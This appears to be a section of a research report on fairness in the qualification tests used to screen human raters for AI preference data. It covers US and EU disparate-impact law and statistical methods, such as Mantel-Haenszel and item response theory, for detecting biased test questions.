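The rule is based on disparate impact, the legal idea that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if it treats everyone alike on paper. In the United States, the idea dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that is highly critical of the doctrine, summarizes the facts. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for employment. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination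 by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Federal agencies then needed to decide which hiring tests to investigate. In 1978 four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The employer then had to show that the test was valid.

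Watkins and Chen trace the 80% threshold to California guidance from 1972 and could find no official justification for it. According to an account from the committee that devised it, some members wanted 70% and others wanted 90%, so they settled on 80%. They also wanted a simple rule because they couldn't expect the state's staff to run statistical tests. The federal agencies had a similar practical motive, since the EEOC had as many as 80,000 investigations a year at the time and needed to decide which to pursue.

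The Guidelines never treated 0.8 as a strict boundary. A smaller disparity could count if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on small numbers. The agencies described the rule as a practical way to direct their attention, not a legal definition of discrimination.

### What happens after a low ratio

A low ratio doesn't settle a lawsuit. Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, a disparate-impact case has had three steps:

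1. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Suppose group B's members are employees in the United States and sue over the rater test with the 0.67 ratio. With 300 applicants and a z of 3.3, they would have a good chance at the first step. With 30 applicants they probably wouldn't, even though the ratio is the same. The developer would then need to show that the test relates to the job. That is easy for a question that checks whether someone can read a caption. It is harder for a question about whether a joke is offensive, if the only evidence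 for the right answer is that the researchers chose it.

The three-stage process with a combined ratio of 0.61 would be harder to challenge. Under the Guidelines, employers were supposed to look at the total selection process, but plaintiffs in court have to identify the specific practice responsible. Under the 1991 law, they can challenge a process as a whole only if its parts can't be separated for analysis, and a language test is easy to separate from a trial period. If each stage had a ratio of 0.85, they might be unable to prove much about any one of them.

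Fixing the gap has its own legal risks. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The 1991 law also forbids employers to use different cutoffs for different races or sexes. A developer could lower the pass mark for everyone or replace a bad question, but it couldn't set a lower pass mark for group B alone.

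### What the critics would use instead

A ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and courts give more weight to significance tests. Watkins and Chen's main complaint is about software that presents the rule as the legal test. Researchers on fairness in AI turned the rule into a formula, named the formula "disparate impact", and built it into popular toolkits, so a programmer can run one line of code and believe that it has answered a legal question.

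Watkins and Chen would replace the single number with the full legal analysis, which involves choosing a relevant population, picking a statistical test that suits the facts, showing that the practice caused the difference, and examining the employer's justification. If a workable, less discriminatory alternative exists, the organisation should adopt it and then assess the new process from the beginning. They think this analysis needs a lawyer, and that computer scientists can help with the statistics.

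Raghavan and Kim agree that the rule isn't a legal test, but they also criticize significance tests. All such tests compare how often groups are selected, not whether the selections were correct. A qualification test that admits 60% of each group would look perfect even if it picked the best people from group A and picked at random from group B. Raghavan and Kim worry that once developers start designing a test to produce the right ratio, they will stop asking why the disparity arose.

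They would keep comparisons of selection rates but combine them with other measures that a developer can take while it is still building the test. At that stage, the developer often has data on how well people performed, so it can check accuracy as well as pass rates. A court reviewing a finished process usually can't check accuracy, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Nor does anyone know how rejected raters would have done, unless the developer lets some of them do a little paid work.

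These criticisms are strong when 0.8 is used as proof of fairness, but they matter less when the aim is only to learn how a screen changed the rater pool. The ratio measures that change directly, and a drop in group B's share from a third of the applicants to a quarter of the raters is clear without a legal threshold. However, the ratio can't show whether members of B failed because of poor reading, unfamiliar wording or different opinions, so we need to look at individual questions to find the reason.

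### US policy since April 2025

In April 2025 President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw's review *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the EEOC's instructions include dismissing lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the EEOC dropped the disparate-impact theory as a result.

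In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department followed in July 2026 and will now treat school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

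The most important step for employment tests came on June 9, 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines were unconstitutional. It reasoned that almost every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to keep their numbers even, and the government can't constitutionally pressure them to do that. The office therefore wants disparate impact used only to detect probable intentional discrimination.

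This would make the three steps much weaker. Plaintiffs would need stronger proof that the specific practice caused the disparity, and that an alternative would work just as well at no greater cost. Employers would only have to show that a practice was a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, knowledge tests and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job, and would allow liability only for practices with "no plausible job-relatedness".

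This list includes the kinds of requirement that Duke Power lost over in *Griggs*. The office answers that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Supreme Court's stated reasoning didn't depend on it. The Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent does not save a test that works as a "built-in headwind".

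Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders object on similar grounds. They say the Supreme Court has enforced the bans on intentional discrimination and on disparate impact side by side for years. They also criticize the opinion for relying on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Antonin Scalia wrote and no other justice joined. In the opinion's favour, the Court warned in 2015 that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. But it responded by limiting disparate-impact claims and allowed them to continue.

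Under the office's reading, almost any rater test would survive a challenge. Even the question about the offensive joke is plausibly connected to a job that involves judging such jokes. But the opinion binds only the EEOC, and it is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

The federal government is also moving to drop the Uniform Guidelines. Its personnel office removed references to them from its hiring rules, effective July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). The EEOC sent its plan to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, though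 such dates are often delayed.

According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), rescission would take away employers' official method for proving that a test is valid. But Title VII would still include disparate impact, and private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it. Some states and cities are adopting their own disparate-impact standards and mandatory bias audits for automated hiring tools. The article advises employers to keep analyzing their data, but through lawyers so that the results stay confidential. The advice is sensible for employers, but if AI developers follow it, outsiders will be even less likely to see pass rates by group.

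### Does the law protect raters?

Many raters fall outside Title VII, whatever happens to the Guidelines, because the statute protects employees and people who apply to become employees. Amazon Mechanical Turk and similar marketplaces classify their workers as independent contractors. Courts look past that label to the actual relationship, especially how much control the company has over the work. A vendor that sets raters' hours and supervises them closely may therefore be their employer, while a client who posts a ten-minute task probably isn't.

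Independent contractors do have some protection under Section 1981, a federal law from 1866 that bans racial discrimination in making contracts, including contracts with freelancers. But the person suing must prove that the discrimination was intentional. A ratio of 0.67, or even 0.21, wouldn't be enough without other evidence.

Raters abroad have even less protection. Title VII doesn't apply to foreign citizens who work outside the United States, although it protects American citizens abroad who work for American companies. A Filipino rater in Manila who fails an American developer's test would have to rely on Philippine law. A country rule like Meta's therefore mostly excludes people who couldn't sue under Title VII. Employees in the United States could challenge an English test under Title VII, because it may disproportionately exclude people of certain national origins.

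Title VII also doesn't cover some traits that matter for training a model, such as political opinion and level of education. A screen could turn away most conservatives, or most people without a degree, and change the preference data a great deal without breaking that law, as long as it didn't also have a disparate impact by race or another protected trait.

A developer that wants a more representative pool can't simply hire by race. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that diversity is never a business necessity. Title VII lets employers require a particular religion, sex or national origin in rare cases where the job depends on it, but not a particular race. A rater's race therefore can't count as a qualification, even when the job is to judge how a message comes across to people of that race. This fits OpenAI's explanation that legal reasons prevented it from choosing InstructGPT's contractors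 by demographic criteria.

European law is broader. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, gave member states until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to platforms that organise paid work in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. Its rules on automated management cover both employees and the self-employed when software makes or supports decisions about recruitment, access to tasks or account suspension.

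A marketplace that automatically scores a qualification test and then unlocks rating tasks would probably fall under these rules, but a researcher who reads applicants' answers and picks 40 people by hand probably wouldn't. Platforms must tell people, including those still going through selection, about the automated systems. At least every two years, they must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, including whether workers are treated equally. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must take steps to prevent it, such as changing the system or turning it off.

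The directive sets no minimum ratio of pass rates. It bars these automated systems from inferring people's ethnic origin or political opinions, so a platform that wanted to compare pass rates by ethnicity would probably have to ask people directly. The directive covers only work done in the EU, so it does not protect a rater in Nairobi.

The EU's older Race Equality Directive, from 2000, may be more useful to a rater who fails a biased test. It bans indirect discrimination, which is close to disparate impact, in selection criteria for self-employment as well as for jobs. If a criterion puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, the company must show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The directive doesn't cover differences in treatment based on nationality, so it is of little use against country rules. But a freelance rater in Lisbon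 could use it to challenge a test's unequal effects on an ethnic group, whereas a freelancer in Boston who sued under Section 1981 would have to prove that the company meant to discriminate.

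## How can a biased test question be told from a real difference in skill?

Two groups can pass a fair test at different rates. Suppose a screen checks whether people can read English captions. If a larger share of group A than group B reads English fluently, a larger share of A will pass. But the same gap could appear if both groups read equally well and the captions contained slang that only A knew. The adverse impact ratio can't distinguish these cases because it compares only pass rates.

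To tell a biased question from a real difference in skill, we need to compare people from groups A and B who are equally good at the job. Test designers call this differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, where an "item" is a single question. A question shows DIF if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), a history of the subject, traces the idea to Scheuneman's 1979 work.

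### Comparing people of equal ability

Analysts call the group they are worried about the focal group, and the comparison group the reference group. Suppose 200 reference applicants and 100 focal applicants take a reading test. 160 reference applicants and 20 focal applicants are strong readers, and the rest are weak. On one question, strong readers have an 80% chance of answering correctly and weak readers a 50% chance, whatever their group. We would expect 148 of the reference group (74%) and 56 of the focal group (56%) to get it right. The ratio of those rates is 0.76, which is below four-fifths, but the question has no DIF, since equally good readers from both groups do equally well on it.

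Briggs's course text *Differential Item Functioning* analyzes a real mathematics test that 1,500 students took. Boys outscored girls by more than five percentage points on eight of the 31 questions. After matching students on their total scores, Briggs found moderate differential item functioning (DIF) in only two of those eight. A third question also had moderate DIF, although girls led by just three points on it. The size of the raw gap was therefore a poor guide to which questions needed further review.

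The analyst needs to match people on ability, and usually does so by their total score on the same test. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) explains this practice at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test maker. Total scores aren't perfect, but ETS designs its tests carefully and checks them for reliability and validity, so people with the same score are reasonably close in whatever the test measures. A ten-question quiz for raters may have no evidence of reliability or validity.

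### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published a method in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, discussed its use on test questions. It has five steps:

1. Sort everyone into bands by total score, so that people in the same band have roughly the same ability.
2. For each band, make a two-by-two table that shows how many people in each group got the question right and how many got it wrong.
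3. Combine the tables into a single figure, the common odds ratio, or alpha.
4. Convert alpha to the scale that ETS uses, called delta.
5. Assign the question to category A, B or C, according to how large delta is and whether chance could explain it.

Suppose 200 reference raters and 100 focal raters have answered a gold question. Half of each group is in the high band and half in the low band, so the two groups did equally well on the test as a whole.

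| Score band | Group | Matched the key | Missed | Odds of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Reference | 80 | 20 | 4.00 |
| High | Focal | 30 | 20 | 1.50 |
| Low | Reference | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Low | Focal | 15 | 35 | 0.43 |

The reference group's odds are 2.67 times the focal group's in the high band and 2.33 times in the low band. Alpha is a weighted average of these two ratios:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

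In each band, A and B are the numbers of reference raters who matched and missed the key, C and D are the same numbers for focal raters, and N is everyone in the band. For this question,

α = (80 × 20/150 + 50 × 35/150) / (20 × 30/150 + 50 × 15/150) = 22.33 / 9.00 ≈ 2.48

A reference rater's odds of matching the key are therefore about two and a half times those of a focal rater with a similar total score. The conversion to delta is

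Δ = −2.35 × ln(2.48) ≈ −2.14

The logarithm makes the scale symmetrical, so an alpha of 2 gives −1.63 and an alpha of ½ gives +1.63. A negative delta means the question is harder for the focal group than for matched members of the reference group.

In *The Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, the US government's National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) sets out essentially the same categories as ETS for its national school tests. A question is in category A if delta is smaller than 1 in either direction or isn't significantly different from zero. It is in category C if delta is at least 1.5 in either direction and significantly beyond 1. All other questions are in category B. A delta of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5 between the groups, and a delta of 1.5 to about 1.9.

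The gold question's delta of −2.14 is large enough for a C rating, but its magnitude must also be significantly greater than 1. The standard error is about 0.62, so the magnitude is (2.14 − 1)/0.62, or about 1.8, standard errors above 1. That is enough for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires 1.645, but not for a two-sided test, which requires 1.96. The question is therefore narrowly a C under the one-sided test and a B under the two-sided test.

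With a fifth as many people in every cell, alpha and delta would be the same, but delta would no longer differ significantly from zero, and the question would drop to category A. An A can therefore mean that a question is fair or that too few people answered it. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often has low detection rates even with large samples.

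One biased question may not change many outcomes, but several can. If every applicant has a 90% chance of matching the key on each question of Meta's ten-question test, about 74% pass. If bias lowers focal applicants' chance to 70% on one question, 66% of them pass. If it does so on three questions, 50% of them pass, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.68. Biases can also cancel out if some questions favour one group and some the other, so an analyst should check the direction of DIF as well as its size.

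### Is a question with DIF unfair?

When one group finds a question easier than another group with the same total score, whether the question is fair depends on whether the cause of the difference is part of what the test is supposed to measure. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer on a licensing test for nurses. Women may find it easier than men with the same total score, but the question is fair if all nurses ought to know the answer. The same question might be unfair on a test of general knowledge.

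A similar distinction applies to raters. Suppose a question depends on knowing Nigerian slang, and Nigerian applicants do better on it than other applicants with the same overall score. That knowledge is useful for rating replies to Nigerian users, but requiring it for a job checking arithmetic creates an irrelevant hurdle.

A question can also show DIF because the total score mostly measures a different skill. Zieky describes a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. People with equal totals are mostly equal at algebra, so if the groups differ in how much geometry they know, the geometry questions will show DIF even though there's nothing wrong with them. In a rater test with eight grammar questions and two on tone, the tone questions could show DIF for the same reason.

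Someone therefore has to read each flagged question and judge why the groups differ. At ETS, test makers can use a category C question only if the test specifications require it and they judge that the cause isn't bias. They must write down the reason, and another reviewer must agree. If ETS finds such a question after people have taken the test, staff who didn't work on the test review it, sometimes with outside reviewers, and remove it before reporting scores if it may be unfair. A rater screen could copy this procedure fairly easily. Its reviewers would need to include people who can see why a careful applicant from the focal group might choose a different answer from the key, because the people who wrote the key may not.

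### Logistic regression and item response theory

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure boils each question down to one odds ratio, which works well if the gap between the groups is similar at every level of ability. Logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a right answer from several factors at once, can also detect gaps that vary:

ln(odds of a match) = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × group + b₃ × ability × group

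"Group" is 0 for reference raters and 1 for focal raters. The analyst fits the equation with ability alone, then adds the group term, then the last term, checking after each addition whether the predictions improve more than chance would explain.

If adding the group term improves the model's fit, the question has uniform DIF, meaning one group has an advantage at every level of ability. For the worked gold question, with the score band as the measure of ability, b₂ is about −0.91. A focal rater's odds of answering correctly are therefore e^−0.91, or 0.40, times those of a matched reference rater, which is the reciprocal of the earlier ratio of 2.48.

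If the last term improves the fit, the DIF is non-uniform, meaning that the size of the advantage depends on ability and the advantage may switch from one group to the other. Suppose a gold question asks whether a comment with a mild British swear word is offensive, and the keyed answer is no. Native speakers who read well know the word is mild, and 80 of 100 match the key. Careless native speakers react to the swearing, and only 40 of 100 match. Strong readers among the non-native speakers learned the word as a swear word, and 25 of 50 match. Weaker non-native readers don't recognize the word and see nothing wrong with the comment, so 35 of 50 match.

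The native speakers have the advantage in the high band and the non-native speakers in the low band. In the Mantel-Haenszel formula, both sums come to 2,600/150, so alpha is 1 and delta is 0. The procedure misses this bias, although the question penalizes non-native speakers for knowing more English. Logistic regression would detect the bias through b₃.

Item response theory, a family of models of how people answer test questions, explains what both methods are trying to detect. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each person has an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and the chance of a right answer is

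P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

This is the same curve a reward model uses, with ability minus difficulty in place of the gap between two rewards. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A fair question has one curve for everyone. Uniform DIF means the question has a different difficulty, β, for each group, which shifts the curve sideways. If β is 0.91 higher for the focal group, as in the worked question, people in that group have a 29% chance when equally able people in the reference group have a 50% chance. Non-uniform DIF means one group's curve is steeper, which requires a model with an extra parameter for slope.

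Under the Rasch model, a question with identical item response curves for both groups also shows no differential item functioning (DIF) in the Mantel-Haenszel procedure if the analyst uses a suitable matching score. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, credits this result to Holland and Thayer.

*Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) describes a test for differential item functioning (DIF) that compares two models. One gives both groups the same question difficulties, and the other lets the difficulties differ between groups. The test statistic is G² = 2 ln(L_v / L_c), where L_v is the likelihood of the data under the model with varying difficulties and L_c is the likelihood under the model with shared ones. A large value is evidence of DIF.

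The analyst can't identify biased questions just by fitting a separate model to each group and comparing the difficulties. Briggs points out that each model sets its own group's average ability to zero, so a real difference in ability would show up as a difference in every question's difficulty. To link the two scales, the analyst has to hold some questions fixed and assume that they are fair, which is a particular problem for rater screens.

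### When the answer key reflects one group's views

Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis compares each question with the rest of the test, so it can't detect bias that affects every question in the same way.

Suppose a reference group and a focal group of applicants are equally careful, but the answer key reflects the reference group's taste on all ten questions. Reference applicants have an 80% chance of matching the key on each question, and focal applicants have a 60% chance. With a pass mark of nine, 38% of the reference group pass, compared with 5% of the focal group.

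We can now apply the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, with each total score as its own band. Because all the questions are equally hard, a person who matched the key on seven of them has a 7 in 10 chance of having matched any particular one, whichever group they belong to. The same reasoning applies to every other score. Alpha is therefore 1 and delta is 0 for all ten questions, so each is rated A, even though the test excludes almost the entire focal group.

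If every question on a test is biased against a group, nobody can use scores from that test alone to tell bias from a real difference in ability. Briggs calls this the fundamental problem. School tests have a partial defence, because mathematicians would agree on most of a mathematics test's answers whatever their background. A screening test that uses researchers' opinions as its answer key lacks that defence. If the researchers share a taste for blunt answers, that taste may affect every question, and applicants who prefer gentle answers will look like less able raters.

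Most screens probably mix questions of fact and taste, which causes a different problem. Suppose four of the ten questions are factual and both groups answer them correctly 90% of the time. On the six questions of taste, reference applicants match the key 90% of the time and focal applicants 60%. Among applicants who score seven out of ten, those in the reference group match the key on 70% of both kinds of question. Those in the focal group match it on about 90% of the factual questions and about 56% of the questions of taste.

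The questions of taste would show a delta of about −1.4 at this score. The factual questions would show a delta of about +3.2, as if they were heavily biased in favour of the focal group, because a focal applicant needs to do better on the facts to reach the same total. The factual questions are fair, yet they look the most biased, and an analyst can't tell from the numbers alone which set is biased.

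### Purification and anchor items

The usual remedy for a contaminated matching score is purification. ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes the questions with high DIF from the matching score, and repeats the analysis with the cleaned score. Some software repeats these steps until it flags the same questions twice in a row. Zwick found that purification helps when the DIF is mostly in one direction but can make detection worse when it is balanced, and recommends it when the likely pattern is unknown.

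Purification depends on most of the test being fair. In the example with four factual questions and six of taste, it would remove the wrong questions. The factual questions have the largest deltas, so an analyst who removed only the category C questions would remove those four. The matching score would then consist entirely of taste questions. These would show no DIF, and the gap between the groups on them would look like a difference in ability.

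A better remedy is to choose anchor items in advance. These are questions that the analyst assumes are fair and uses to match people before checking the others. For a rater screen, they should have factual answers that don't depend on anyone's outlook, like the question about the woman in the white dress and the sailboat. If we match people on the four factual questions in the same example, the two groups turn out equally able, and the questions of taste show an obvious bias, with an alpha of 6 and a delta of −4.2.

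Four easy anchor questions can only roughly separate careful people from careless ones, and they measure reading and attention, not judgment about tone or humour. If the groups match on the factual questions but differ on questions of taste, reading skill doesn't explain the difference. Whether the difference matters still depends on whether the developer wants raters to apply company policy or give their own views.

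Factual answer keys can also be wrong. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 459 raters answered reading questions from SQuAD, a standard dataset with a fixed answer for each question. The researchers examined 50 answers marked as errors and found that in eight, the rater was right and the key was wrong. Raters with graduate degrees did better overall. If this reflects better reading, as the researchers suggest, it is a real difference in skill, and matching raters on such questions would correctly account for it.

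Developers could also match people by their scores on a separate test. Duolingo, which sells an online English test, checks its questions for DIF by age, nationality and native language. A score from a test like this would be a reasonable way to find out whether applicants who miss a gold question read English less well, but not whether they were paying attention when they answered it.

### Separate keys and cultural consensus

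The developer could also drop the assumption that each question has one correct answer, and build a separate key for each group from the answers of careful people within it. On the joke about the priest, the key might be "offensive" for devout Catholics and "not offensive" for everyone else. A careful person from either group could then match their group's key, while someone who clicked at random would miss about half the time.

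Scoring each group against its own answer key can help diagnose a biased question. If applicants from one group do badly on the researchers' key but well on their own group's key, they are probably careful people who hold different views. Using separate keys to decide who gets the job is harder to defend. Catholics disagree with one another about jokes, and a separate key would penalize a Catholic who found a joke funny when most Catholics didn't. Someone also has to choose the groups. For employees in the United States, separate keys by race or sex would probably conflict with the 1991 law that forbids separate cutoffs.

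Cultural consensus models, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, estimate a test's answer key from the answers people give. An anthropologist who asks villagers which plants cure a fever doesn't know in advance what the local answers are or which villagers are well informed. The model estimates both from how often the villagers agree with each other.

Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and rater i knows the local answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses. Two raters agree whenever both know the answer, and half the time otherwise, so

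P(i and j agree) = ½ + ½ × Dᵢ × Dⱼ

Say raters 1 and 2 agree on 70% of questions, 1 and 3 on 74%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. Then D₁D₂ is 0.40, D₁D₃ is 0.48 and D₂D₃ is 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives D₁² = 0.64, so D₁ is 0.8. By the same method, D₂ is 0.5 and D₃ is 0.6. The developer now knows which raters are best informed without having written a key, and can estimate the key by giving those raters' answers more weight.

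The method assumes that everyone shares one culture. Careful raters from a minority who agree with the majority on half the questions would match its answers about as often as someone tossing a coin. In a pool made up mostly of the majority, a model with a single answer key would therefore estimate their knowledge at close to zero. But these raters agree with one another more often than coin-tossers do, so an analyst can find them by looking for a second cluster of agreement, and some versions of the model estimate several keys at once. This requires enough members of the minority to form a visible cluster, because the model can't distinguish a single careful dissenter from someone guessing.

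AI researchers use closely related models. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, estimate the true answer to each question together with each rater's accuracy and each question's difficulty. They tested the model on five dentists' ratings of about 4,000 X-rays and on judgments by nearly 200 Mechanical Turk workers about whether one sentence implied another. Because the model accounts for how hard each X-ray is to read, missing a difficult cavity counts less against a dentist's estimated accuracy than missing an obvious one.

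But the model assumes that every question has one true answer and that no rater does worse than chance. Those assumptions are sensible for tooth decay. If the question were whether a joke is offensive, the model could represent a rater who consistently disagreed with the consensus only as someone whose answers carry almost no information.

### What studies of raters have found

No one appears to have published a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis of a rater qualification test. The closest studies examine the ratings people give after they are hired.

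Some studies test for measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way for every group. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single question. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), people rated possible hate speech on several scales, such as whether it made groundless accusations or stirred up fear of a group. The ratings followed different statistical patterns among older and younger people, and among people with different personalities, so the same score may not have meant the same thing in each group. The researchers caution that these patterns don't directly show how people's beliefs about hate speech differ.

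Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) came closest to a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, which studied how raters' identities related to their ratings of hate speech. Raters were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group. If researchers from outside that group wrote the answer key for a qualification test, they might count these answers as mistakes, even though the raters may have noticed something the researchers missed.

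*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) compared how different groups labelled the same comments and found that young people and non-native English speakers were less likely to call a comment attacking, aggressive or toxic. The researchers conclude that the groups apply different criteria. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't match people on reading ability, so it doesn't show whether non-native speakers have a higher threshold for toxicity or miss some insults.

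Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if raters disagree because their values differ, a developer might train models that adapt to different users, but if raters understand the question differently, the developer should fix the question. They point out that consistency checks can't detect differences in interpretation, since a rater may understand a word in the same unusual way every time. They recommend DIF analysis as one of the tools that might detect these differences.

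Researchers have used DIF methods on tasks that look a lot like rating. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) examines differences by age, income and gender on a computer-based test. In one exercise, people read emails in a simulated inbox and sorted the senders into "can come" and "cannot come". The researchers also used records of each action people took, which can capture factors unrelated to the ability being tested, such as unfamiliarity with the software. A rater platform could use similar records to check whether older applicants fail a labelling test because they misjudge the text or because they struggle with the software.

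### A full analysis, from a physics test

*Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (Meyer, Griston and colleagues, 2026) shows how much work a DIF analysis takes. The team wrote a 20-question test for university students and revised it over several rounds.

The team found some of the bias by interviewing instructors, before running any statistics. The instructors said that physicists and computer scientists often number and order quantum bits differently, so a student could reason correctly and still be marked wrong under the other field's convention. The team rewrote or dropped the affected questions. Designers of a rater screen could use similar interviews to find words, such as "helpful," that applicants interpret differently.

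The final version had 777 usable responses from 55 courses. To remove people who were clicking at random, the researchers treated any answer given within five seconds as a guess and excluded students who guessed on more than 20% of the questions, which removed 6.5% of the sufficiently complete responses. Since the rule uses only response time, it can't exclude anyone for disagreeing with the answer key, although it could exclude a very fast reader.

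They then compared men with everyone else, and students from underrepresented racial minorities with other students. For each comparison, they estimated every question's difficulty separately in the two groups, put the estimates on a common scale, and tested whether the estimates differed. Testing 20 fair questions at the usual 5% level would produce about one false alarm, so they also corrected for the number of tests.

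No question showed significant or sizable DIF by gender. Three questions had deltas between 1 and 1.5 by race, but none was statistically significant, and two of the three favoured the minority students. The researchers concluded that these questions should be monitored but weren't a substantive threat to fairness. That seems reasonable, particularly since the differences didn't all favour the same group. Still, the evidence of fairness is weaker for race than for gender, because the moderate differences by race may be either noise or real DIF that the sample was too small to confirm.

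### Small samples and missing demographics

Meyer and colleagues studied only race and gender because they didn't have enough students to study more. Rater screens will often have far fewer people. For its national school tests, NCES uses a guideline of 700 students in the larger group and 300 in the smaller. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of tens of thousands of questions. It required at least 100 students in each group, and its estimates were less precise when the focal group was small.

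Linacre's *Differential Item Functioning DIF Sample Size Nomogram* gives a formula for the smallest difference a study can detect. With 100 people in the focal group and 1,000 in the reference group, a question's difficulty must differ by about 0.4 on the Rasch scale, or 0.9 in delta, to be statistically significant. With 20 people in each group, it must differ by about 1.2, or 2.8 in delta. That is nearly twice the size at which ETS starts to consider a question for category C, so a screen with 40 applicants could contain several badly biased questions without any reaching significance.

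Some qualification tests have enough applicants to check for biased questions. Li and colleagues had 1,000 applicants at Meta, which would meet the NCES guideline if 700 were from one group and 300 from another. But a developer has to keep the answers of everyone who attempts the test. The 29 people who passed must have matched the key on nearly every question, so their answers alone would be almost useless for finding biased questions. Smaller developers could combine answers from several rounds of hiring if they reuse the same questions. Zwick suggests that better rules for combining data and flagging questions would let analysts use smaller samples than ETS required at the time.

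The analyst also needs to know which group each person belongs to. Meyer and colleagues had to leave out students who skipped the demographic questions, and they merged several racial groups into one to get enough people. Merging can hide a problem if a question is unusually hard for one of the merged groups and unusually easy for another, because the combined group may then show no differential item functioning (DIF).

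Applicants have more reason than students to keep demographic details private, because they may worry the answers will affect whether they get the work. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT raters was anonymous, which protected them but also means no one can link their nationality, age or education to their answers on the screening test.

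## Which groups fail attention checks, language tests and work-history requirements?

No AI developer appears to have published pass rates by demographic group for a screen used to collect preference data. Some research papers report an overall rate, such as the 33% who passed the social-norms test for *EgoNormia*. *SafeTutors* (2026), a study of how safely AI tutors behave, also reports pass rates by school subject. Its researchers asked people on Prolific, a recruitment site for paid research, to confirm or reject the risk label on each of ten tutoring conversations. Eight of 11 people passed in mathematics, eight of 12 in physics and eight of ten in chemistry. The researchers could also have reported pass rates by age or first language, although 33 people would be too few to reveal much.

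The best evidence on who fails comes from survey research. Political scientists have used attention checks for years, and they often know the age, sex and education of the people who failed.

### Attention checks in surveys

Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) gave four attention checks to national online samples in the United States, and between a third and a half of respondents failed. *Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) reports that young, Black, male and less educated people were more likely to fail in that study. *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* (Rettig and Blom) instead cites the same results as showing barely any difference by education.

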